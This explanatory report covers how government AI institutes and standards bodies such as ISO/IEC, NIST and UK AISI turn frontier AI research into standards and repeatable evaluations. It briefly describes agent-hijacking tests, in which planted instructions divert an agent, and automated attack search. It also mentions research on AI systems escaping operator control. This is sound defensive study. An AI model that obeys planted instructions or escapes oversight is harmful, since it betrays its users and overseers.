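# How government technical bodies turn frontier AI research into standards

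## What standards are, who makes them, and what an intermediary does

Standards for artificial intelligence are agreed documents on how to describe, build, test or manage AI systems. Companies use them to show customers and authorities that they work carefully, and lawmakers use them to supply technical detail that a statute leaves open. Much of that detail has not yet been agreed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that run on them. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. They include the UK AI Security Institute and a US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. These institutes act as intermediaries between AI safety researchers and the officials who write and enforce rules,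 partly by turning research findings into tests and documents that officials can apply.

### Standard, technical specification and guideline

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard more narrowly than everyday speech does, as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* adopts this definition and is based on 50 interviews with people who write or use AI standards. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it, but it contains no test that a model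 has to pass.

A technical specification is more detailed and sets exact requirements, such as how to run a given test. Roberts and Ziosi give the performance and safety benchmarks of MLCommons, an industry consortium, as examples. A standard might require a developer to evaluate a model for harmful output, and a benchmark of this kind then specifies the test items and the scoring. ISO and IEC also use "Technical Specification", with capitals, as a label for a document's status. Under their current rule book (ISO/IEC, 2026), a committee may publish one when the subject is still under development. One example is ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 document on measuring and treating unwanted bias in AI systems.

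A guideline is advice that an agency publishes on its own authority, without the consensus procedure of a standards organisation. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations put general principles of AI governance into practice, is a guideline, although journalists and companies often call it a standard. NIST's March 2026 slide deck, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, separates the agency's own voluntary guidelines from standards in the strict sense. The two categories are not fully separate, though, because some formal standards now cite the Framework.

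### Why a voluntary standard can bind

ISO cannot force firms to follow its standards. A legislature or agency can make a standard mandatory by citing it in a legal text, or it can accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with the law, as the European Union plans to do under its AI Act. Large customers can have a similar effect by refusing to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade also puts some pressure on governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. However, it allows broad exceptions where a standard would not serve a legitimate policy aim, so national rules still diverge.

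AI companies may feel less of this pressure today. Commercial pressure works best where a few big buyers dominate a supply chain. General-purpose models are used in every sector, and Roberts and Ziosi argue that no buyer has comparable leverage over the models' developers. Their interviewees said that most international AI standards have few adopters, and described ISO/IEC 42001, which some companies have begun to use, as an exception. No public dataset records who follows which standard, so that judgement currently relies on insiders' reports.

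### The organisations and who votes in them

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are the three standards organisations with formal WTO recognition. ISO and IEC are private bodies whose members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). They do most of their AI work through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). According to ISO, SC 42 was set up in 2017 and ANSI runs its secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, lists SC 42's fields as basic concepts, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42.

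Each country has one vote in SC 42, whatever its size, but influence does not come only from votes. Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that established technology companies help shape the positions of several countries by placing experts on their national committees, while delegations from poorer countries are small and often abstain.

Outside organisations can join SC 42 as liaisons, which can comment but not vote. ISO's list of liaisons includes the European Commission, the OECD and MLCommons, but no national AI institute. One would be unlikely to qualify, because ISO/IEC rules require liaison organisations to be multinational. Government scientists instead take part through their country's national body. NIST staff work on many SC 42 projects this way, including a data format for reporting AI incidents. NIST describes itself as one of many stakeholders in the American standards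 system.

The other organisations differ mainly in who their members are:

- The ITU is a United Nations agency, and its members are states. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, reports criticism that its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large US companies have left. Its AI standards deal mostly with AI in communication networks.
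- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individuals and companies, and not countries, take part. Fort doubts that it is truly international, given how many participants are based in the United States. It has published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. National bodies vote there too, but the votes of larger countries weigh more. The two organisations are writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act and take over some ISO/IEC texts for the purpose.
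- ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, admits companies, research bodies and public authorities as direct members, though national bodies vote on its formal European Standards.

### From proposal to publication

The AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks this field, describes six stages that all these organisations share in some form (*Standards at a glance*). The details below are from ISO and IEC, which share a single set of procedures for the first time. ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the procedures' effective date.

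| Stage | What happens | Time allowed and condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members of the committee vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 by decision of the chair; two-thirds in favour, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five countries that commit experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period; the experts must reach consensus |
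| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft, and the committee responds to every comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | 6 weeks; same thresholds as at the enquiry stage |
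| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

Committees can skip some steps. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, for example, goes straight to publication.

Two features of the procedure matter to anyone who hopes to feed research into it. First, according to ISO's guide to voting, the members of the working group, where most of the text is drafted, act as independent experts and not as national delegates. Second, ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description. An objector has no veto, but the leaders have to try in good faith to resolve the opposition.

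At their default lengths, the comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks. Drafting, meetings and revisions take up the rest of the time. Roberts and Ziosi give a total of 18, 24 or 36 months, which reflects the separate timetables that ISO used until this autumn. Under the new rules, every project has the same limit. It is cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee has obtained a single extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results from a draft test method does not count towards the limit. That exemption could be useful for AI evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or helps people to do), because such tests often lack agreement between laboratories.

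Some ISO and IEC documents can be published faster than a full standard. A Technical Specification can go from working draft to an eight-week ballot without the enquiry stage. A Publicly Available Specification, which is reserved for urgent market needs, requires only a simple majority, but the committee must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. Even these take months, and a frontier developer may release several models in the time a full standard takes.

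### Standards that make things fit together and standards that limit harm

Whether firms take part in setting a standard depends on what the standard is for. Some standards let separate products work together. If two railways use different gauges, a train cannot run from one to the other, and both companies lose business. Firms in that position want a common standard and will often write one without government prompting. Roberts and Ziosi call these interconnectivity standards, and include standard contracts and licences that make it easier for organisations to deal with each other.

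Other standards limit what economists call externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than the party that causes them. When a factory installs a filter, it pays for the filter and the people downwind benefit. A firm that acts alone takes on an expense its competitors avoid, so these standards need pressure from law, reputation or customers. Most AI safety standards are of this kind. A developer that spends three months testing for dangerous capabilities bears the whole delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never use the product. A related problem arises when one country's law imposes costs on companies in another. A common international standard can reduce this problem by letting a company meet several countries' rules with one set of practices.

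The interview evidence fits this account, though not perfectly. Participants told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards committees because their products did not need common standards to function and they had no tradition of taking part. Yet some older technology companies were very active in the same committees, which suggests that habit and the wish to influence future rules also matter. AI agents may slightly increase the need for common standards, because agents from different firms have to exchange messages and share tools. NIST works on technical protocols for agents and notes that such protocols sometimes arise outside formal standards organisations, as one would expect where firms already want compatibility.

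ISO tried to write internet standards but lost out to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and nimbler group. Roberts and Ziosi reject this history as a reason for industry consortia to take over AI standards. Internet standards were about connection, so companies had their own reasons to make them work. A consortium has weaker reasons to make rules strict when the rules protect outsiders.

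### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

The outside push usually comes from a regulator, and regulators often lack the knowledge or staff to supply it alone. Textbook accounts of regulation have two parties, one that makes rules and one that must follow them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third. In its model, a regulator (R) acts on a target (T) through an intermediary (I), which can be a company, a charity, a public agency or an international body. The regulator keeps the authority to make the rule but hands over some of the tasks that make it effective, such as interpreting it for particular industries, advising firms, checking what they do and sometimes imposing penalties. The arrangement may rest on a contract, a statute or only the regulator's expectation that someone will step in.

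Food import regulation is a simple example of the use of intermediaries. The US Food and Drug Administration sets binding rules for producers but has a limited number of inspectors, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who monitor food imports. The agency is the regulator and the producers are the targets. The accreditation bodies and the auditors form a chain of intermediaries between them, in which the accreditation bodies check the auditors' competence. Each has something the agency lacks. The auditors have staff on site and know how a processing plant works, and the accreditation bodies give buyers and officials a reason to trust auditors they have never met.

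In the model, intermediaries have four assets: expertise, the practical capacity to act in the field, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. A regulator that finds no suitable intermediary may create one. Intermediaries such as auditors also learn where a rule is vague or unworkable, and their reports give the regulator grounds for revising it.

The same position can be abused. A producer that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one. In 2012 a factory in Karachi burned down shortly after accredited private auditors had certified it. Abbott and Levi-Faur use the term "capture" when one party dominates another, which can happen in several ways in a three-party system. Targets may capture the intermediary. An intermediary that knows much more than the regulator may steer the rules towards its own interests, for instance towards whatever is cheapest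 to check. A regulator may also dominate its intermediary, destroying the independence that made it useful.

### The gap that AI institutes fill

Standards organisations are themselves intermediaries, because legislators cite their documents instead of writing technical rules themselves. For many products, no other intermediary is needed. A shipping container standard specifies dimensions and strength, so manufacturers know what to build and inspectors know what to measure. A frontier AI standard can specify that developers should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, but the field is currently changing too fast for the standard to easily specify which tests to run or what results should cause alarm.

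The knowledge needed to answer those questions is in research papers and test reports, in a form that officials cannot use directly. Suppose a research group reports that a model completed a third of a set of hacking tasks. The figure depends on which tasks the group chose, how many attempts it allowed, what tools the model had and how the group judged success. Another laboratory that changed any of these might get a very different number. A regulator that wants to attach a legal duty to the result needs a procedure that gives roughly the same result whoever runs it, and a threshold that it can defend, perhaps in court, against a company whose model fails the test.

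Fort argues that AI institutes suit this task because they employ technical specialists inside government, can bring companies and researchers together, and already work with their counterparts abroad. When Fort made this argument in September 2024, the institutes had done little on standards. NIST has since ranked methods and metrics for testing AI as urgent and ready for standardisation, but it holds that shared test datasets need more research first, and that techniques for explaining a model's inner workings need much more. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards organisations should rely on the institutes for detailed test methods, as informal intermediaries one level below them, but found the ties between the two weak.

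## The bodies that do this work: mandates, powers and money

Most AI institutes are small technical units inside a ministry or agency. They depend on ministers for money and, in most countries, on developers' goodwill for access to models. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception, because it is also a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared the first seven of these bodies as they stood in autumn 2024. The table covers six of them and adds later figures for the United States and the United Kingdom.

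| Body | Start and parent body | Money and staff | Standards among its main tasks | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (now CAISSI) | November 2023; NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Yes | None |
| UK AISI | November 2023; Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About eight times the US budget; dozens of researchers in 2024 | No; evaluations, research and international coordination | None |
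| EU AI Office | Early 2024; European Commission | €46.5 million to set it up | Yes, including codes of practice | Can demand information and impose sanctions |
| Japan's institute | February 2024; Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Unclear in 2024 | Yes | None |
| Singapore's institute | May 2024, from an existing research centre | $37 million in 2022 | No; research | None |
| Canada's institute | November 2024; federal innovation department | C$50 million | No; evaluations | None |

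### Money, statutes and standards

The British and US governments created their institutes by administrative decision, so ministers can rename or redirect them without a vote in the legislature. Two members of Congress drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which has a section on the US centre, but Congress has not passed it.

Congress controls the centre's money. For fiscal year 2026 it gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the accompanying statement reserves "up to" $10 million of that for the centre. That ceiling equals the $10 million that Araujo and colleagues reported for 2024/25, so the centre's budget has not grown, although its list of tasks has. In April 2026, House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2027 (*House Letter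 FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The IAPS study listed £100 million until 2030, or less than £20 million a year if spread evenly. Either the British budget has grown substantially since 2024 or the older figure covered only the initial grant.

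The best-funded institute does not have the clearest standards mandate. UK AISI has the money and the researchers, but the IAPS study did not list standards among its activities. The US centre has a standards mandate but a small budget, though it can draw on the rest of NIST, which has long experience of standards work. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) divides the field between two units. The Information Technology Laboratory works on measuring trustworthiness and on the US position in technical standards. The centre focuses on the adoption of American AI, competition with China, and security. The division is not strict, because the centre also writes evaluation guidelines.

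### The EU AI Office and the smaller institutes

The European Commission runs the AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models under the AI Act and has a safety unit that does much the same work as an AI safety institute. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site after the May 2024 Seoul summit, points out that the Office has legally guaranteed access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has no enforcement powers. It supports the Office with research on evaluation and has also studied how well international AI standards match the AI Act's requirements. The EU's scientists and enforcers therefore work under the same political executive, whereas the UK's technical staff work in a ministry and have no general AI regulator to serve.

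Japan's institute grew out of the country's leadership of the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI governance in 2023. Developing standards is one of its two main activities. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute funds academic research and does some of its work through the National Research Council. The institute's English abbreviation is CAISI, which the US centre also used from June 2025 until September 2026, so "CAISI" in a document from that period can mean either body.

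Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute, giving it a firmer legal basis than its British and US counterparts. The Ministry of Science and ICT remains responsible for enforcement. India announced its institute in January 2025 under the electronics and IT ministry's AI programme, as a hub that distributes projects to universities and other research organisations.

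### China's counterparts

China has no single body equivalent to an AI institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), started in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies that represents China in meetings with foreign institutes. Araujo and colleagues did not count an earlier Chinese AI Safety Network as an institute because it had so few visible links to government.

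Two older organisations do more of this work. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the detailed documents that China's internet regulator relies on to supervise generative AI services. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, tests models and builds benchmarks. China thus started with a standards committee and a testing academy that already had close ties to regulators, while the UK built a new research group and had to find outlets for its findings. The Chinese state can also approve a TC260 text as a mandatory national standard that binds companies, whereas no AI institute can bind companies by publishing a guideline.

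### The US centre under three names

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency. In its first 14 months, the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes, ran a joint test of an unreleased model with its British counterpart, and issued two drafts of a guideline on misuse of AI models. In January 2025, it published experiments on agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email.

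In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name and changing its mandate. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's current description of the centre, lists six tasks, essentially the same as those Lutnick set in 2025. Some continue the earlier work, such as writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks to national security. Others reflect the new administration's priorities. The centre assesses the AI systems of US adversaries, including possible backdoors, and reports on international competition. It also represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and works with NIST staff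 to secure US "dominance" of international standards.

The last task fits poorly with the consensus procedure of standards organisations. Every active delegation promotes its country's methods there, but experts from other countries may discount technical advice from a body whose stated aim is dominance, even when the advice is sound.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, recommends over 90 federal actions. By NIST's count it names the agency directly in more than 25. Several concern the centre or the guidelines it works with:

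- Build and update evaluations of AI risks to national security.
- Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and publish the results where appropriate.
- Help federal agencies evaluate the AI systems they use.
- Create technical standards for high-security AI data centres, together with defence and intelligence bodies and industry.
- Remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

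The administration's instruction to revise the Framework is an example of political control over a technical document. The administration published the instruction, so anyone can criticise it, and the Framework is voluntary. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised Framework as future work.

The centre's leadership then changed repeatedly. In April 2026 it gained a new director and lost him within days, according to ABC News. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both posts in November.

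The centre's role in policy grew in the same months. In June the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The administration has since run a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and the centre plays a part in it. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the administration also told the centre in June to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

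On 29 September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In technical writing "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but the federal term now covers ordinary software too. Existing legal definitions stay as they are for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

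### Changes of name and changes of work

The September 2026 change seems to affect only vocabulary. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a partner profile that uses the centre's previous name, gives the same mission sentence as NIST does now, with "AI" in place of "SI". By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The mixed terminology could cause minor trouble for standards work, since SC 42 and the other international committees will go on writing "artificial intelligence". Drafters will have to translate US documents before they can reuse definitions from them.

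The June 2025 change went deeper, though much of the technical work carried on. The agent hijacking project shows both the change and the continuity. NIST staff built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether planted instructions could divert an agent from its task. They published their improved code for other evaluators to reuse. After the change of name, the centre added an automated system that searches for attacks by repeatedly varying the successful ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break into each model. A fixed list of attacks often makes a model look more robust than it would be against an attacker who adapts, so the new system is a methodological advance regardless of who is in office. NIST also presents it as a way to compare American and Chinese models, and reports that the Chinese ones are much more vulnerable.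 That result may well be right, but the centre also has a mandate to promote American AI, which makes replication by an outside laboratory more valuable.

The centre's list of publications changed in a similar way. Apart from a joint exercise with UK AISI, the assessments of particular models that NIST lists from after June 2025 concern Chinese systems, from DeepSeek's models to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026. The list also shows that since June 2026 the centre has issued assessments of two Chinese models, practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives people with a task. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The halt seems to apply mainly to American frontier models, and it was a more consequential change than the centre's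 new name.

### Britain's move from safety to security

The British body has had four names. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Bletchley Park hosted the first international AI safety summit. Its original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

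In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Excluding bias was a smaller change, because the institute had put most of its effort into dangerous capabilities from the start. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that security had always been its focus.

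UK AISI also kept its research on AI systems that escape their operators' control, although "security" suggests protection from human attackers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced systems under control. The renaming narrowed the institute's public description more than its research. It did not come with instructions like those given to the US centre to assess rival countries' models and resist foreign regulation.

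### What remains of the 2024 study

Araujo and colleagues identified a "first wave" of institutes in the UK, the US and Japan. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations were their central activity, and their three functions were research, standards and cooperation.

The study's findings about powers and the central place of evaluations still hold for all three bodies. The content of the evaluations has changed less than the political language. In 2024 the study listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse as typical subjects of safety tests, and NIST's current mandate lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The shared safety mandate described in the study has narrowed to a commitment to test for security risks, at least in the official British and US descriptions.

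The study's account of cooperation has aged less well. It described institutes as linking governments, industry and society, and using their technical standing to help countries coordinate. UK AISI still fits that description, and the US centre continues to work with it. But the US centre's mandate now also includes resisting foreign regulation.

The paper anticipated a possible second wave, in France and India, that would give innovation equal weight with safety. France had already changed the theme of the next summit in the series from AI safety to "AI action". But the clearest shift came within the first wave, when the US institute put "innovation" in its name. Because the model required no legislation, it spread quickly between governments, and a new government could change it just as quickly.

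The study also collected three criticisms of the institutes: that they specialised too much, duplicated existing bodies such as standards organisations, and were too close to industry. Duplication has become somewhat less of a concern, since formal standards are rarely as detailed as the institutes' test methods. Closeness to industry remains a problem. The main dispute about the US centre has since become control by ministers, which none of the three criticisms covered.

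### Whether the institutes need more power

Supporters of institutes without enforcement powers argue first that these institutes get better access to models. A developer has less reason to hide a weakness from a body that cannot fine it, and can let that body test a model before release. The US centre's agreements, for example, waive a developer's usual terms of service so that government staff can try to break the model's safeguards. A regulator with legal powers might see the same model later, after the company's lawyers have decided what to disclose.

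The other advantage is speed. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), a summary of the IAPS study, suggests that the institutes escaped much of the usual bureaucracy because they had so little regulatory authority. UK AISI hired researchers from large AI companies and soon opened an office in San Francisco to recruit more. A body that issues binding decisions needs procedures for hearings and appeals, which would slow changes to its tests. Speed also matters for standards, because an institute can revise a draft method within months of learning that the old one no longer works.

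These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence that voluntary access works better than access by right. Voluntary access also lets the developer set the terms. Outside testers can learn much more from a model's internal workings, or from a version without its final safety training, than from the interface that customers use. But a company may offer only that interface, or offer the full model too late for a proper test. It can also withdraw access. An institute whose standing depends on continued access therefore has a reason to avoid harsh findings. Iyer describes this as a risk of regulatory capture, which corresponds in Abbott and Levi-Faur's model to an intermediary being captured by its targets.

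But OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, so industry does not necessarily want a weak institute. OpenAI may believe in independent testing, prefer one federal body to many state regulators, or both. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the centre's focus on security. The group's president, Brad Carson, said that lawmakers should give the centre "sufficient resources and authority" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

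Dependence on ministers is a separate weakness. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Department of Commerce showed the move was needed. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

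Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others reply that a tiny unit several levels down in the Department of Commerce has little influence, and that closeness to the president could bring it attention and money. An institute can gain influence over decisions while its published work loses credibility with outsiders. No one has produced evidence that officials altered a test result. The evidence so far concerns missing publications and withheld documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to give a non-profit group key documents on its voluntary framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

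Failure to publish is particularly damaging to standards work. An official can act on a confidential report, but a standards committee cannot build on a test its members have never seen, and another laboratory cannot try to reproduce it. The US road safety agency, by comparison, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and uses the data to set national standards. It is also part of the executive branch, so an agency inside government can test publicly, provided there is a settled expectation that results will be published even when a manufacturer dislikes them.

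More enforcement power would not by itself make a technical body independent of political leaders. The EU AI Office can demand information from developers, but it belongs to the Commission, whose political leaders also want a competitive European AI industry. A legal right to information makes a body less dependent on companies, but reducing its dependence on ministers takes other measures, such as a duty to publish methods and results after a fixed delay, a fixed term for the director, and multi-year funding. Legislators could adopt these without turning an institute into a regulator, so it would keep most of the trust and speed that its supporters value.

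The turmoil has so far disrupted the US centre's guidelines less than its reports on American models. A testing guide does not name a company or reveal a sensitive capability, so it is easier for a nervous administration to release. The draft on uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

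## From a research result to a repeatable measurement

By mid-2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But an official deciding whether such a model needs stronger safeguards has to know whether it would help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that the written tests leave this question open. To answer it, someone has to define a quantity to measure and a repeatable procedure for measuring it.

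In 2026 NIST published three documents on how to do this:

- AI 800-2, a draft guideline from January, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the main readers are technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems.
- AI 800-3, a report from February, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. Its authors are Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.
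- SP 2400-801, a draft that NIST announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, covers the measurement of uplift.

The table shows where the benchmark documents cover each step. SP 2400-801 applies when the goal is to measure a person's performance rather than the model's.

| Step | What the evaluator writes down | US document |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | The decision that the result will inform | AI 800-2, practice 1.1 |
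| Choose what to measure | A definition of the capability and its limits | AI 800-2, practice 1.1 |
| Build or select tasks | The task set and the reasons for choosing it | AI 800-2, practice 1.2 |
| Bring out the model's full ability | The settings tried and the ones kept | AI 800-2, practice 2.1 |
| Score | The scoring rule and checks on it | AI 800-2, practices 2.1 and 2.4 |
| Estimate uncertainty | A standard error or confidence interval | AI 800-2, practice 3.1; AI 800-3 |
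| Report | Methods, data and the claims they support | AI 800-2, practices 3.2 and 3.3 |

### Naming the risk and choosing what to measure

AI 800-2 calls for evaluators to document both the intended use of a result and the capability they are assessing (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The claim that a model might help someone make a biological weapon is too broad to test. A testable version has a specific user, task and point of comparison. For example, evaluators could test whether the model helps a person with almost no laboratory experience produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, compared with what that person could manage with an ordinary internet connection.

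The next decision is what concept the test should measure, which social scientists call the construct. The most detailed public advice on this comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers that builds on AI 800-2. The network has ten government members, including the United States and the United Kingdom. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define the construct before testing, say what it leaves out, and measure its component skills separately. It also advises them to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is merely related to it, or predicts some later outcome. For example, a set of virology questions measures knowledge directly but is only indirect evidence of the ability to do laboratory work, which also requires handling cells without contaminating them.

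AI 800-2 concentrates on capability, usually expressed as accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this is too narrow. It reports tests of 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, which found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability here means whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles reworded instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail and avoids severe mistakes. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may fail on the same 30% every time, which its operator can plan for, or on a different 30% each time, which is much harder to manage.

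How much this criticism matters depends on the risk. Someone misusing a model can try again after a failure, so capability is the natural thing to measure. A government department buying an agent to process payments should care at least as much about consistency. NIST also wants AI 800-2 to inform procurement, and the Princeton argument is the better one for that purpose.

### Building the tasks

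AI 800-2 helps evaluators select from existing benchmarks. If none fits, someone has to write new tasks, and for security risks the necessary knowledge is often split between government and industry. The data company Scale AI drew on both, for example, to make DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that tests how models respond when the same answer could serve legitimate research or cause harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with the US centre. Specialists from the centre and other parts of government advised on its scope and question categories.

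The tasks also have to be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones. If every leading model scores close to 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. The tasks should also vary in form, because a quirk shared by all the questions can distort the whole score. Human results on the same tasks help show whether a score of 10% is poor or alarming.

Contamination is harder to control. If benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. In July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme called AITE that keeps its test data from developers. Researchers can contribute datasets, and developers can submit models for testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for wrong answers, so a hidden benchmark needs more careful internal checking than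 a public one.

Some subjects do not suit automated benchmarks. According to Smith, AI 800-2 describes these benchmarks as most useful for structured tasks that have verifiable answers and stay stable over time, and less useful where people take part or the answer is a matter of judgement.

### Getting the model's full ability to show

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as misreading an instruction, refusing to answer, or stopping its reasoning too early because the evaluator chose a low-compute setting. Capability elicitation, which AI 800-2 calls performance optimisation, means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. It matters most for dangerous capabilities, because underestimating them could lead a developer to release a model with weak safeguards.

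Elicitation can also produce an overestimate. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. The international network therefore recommends three separate sets of questions:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which the evaluator reads closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings.
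- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which the evaluator does not look at until the settings are final.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can use a smaller share of its questions for tuning. The split is a bigger problem for a small benchmark, because it may leave only a few dozen questions for the reported score.

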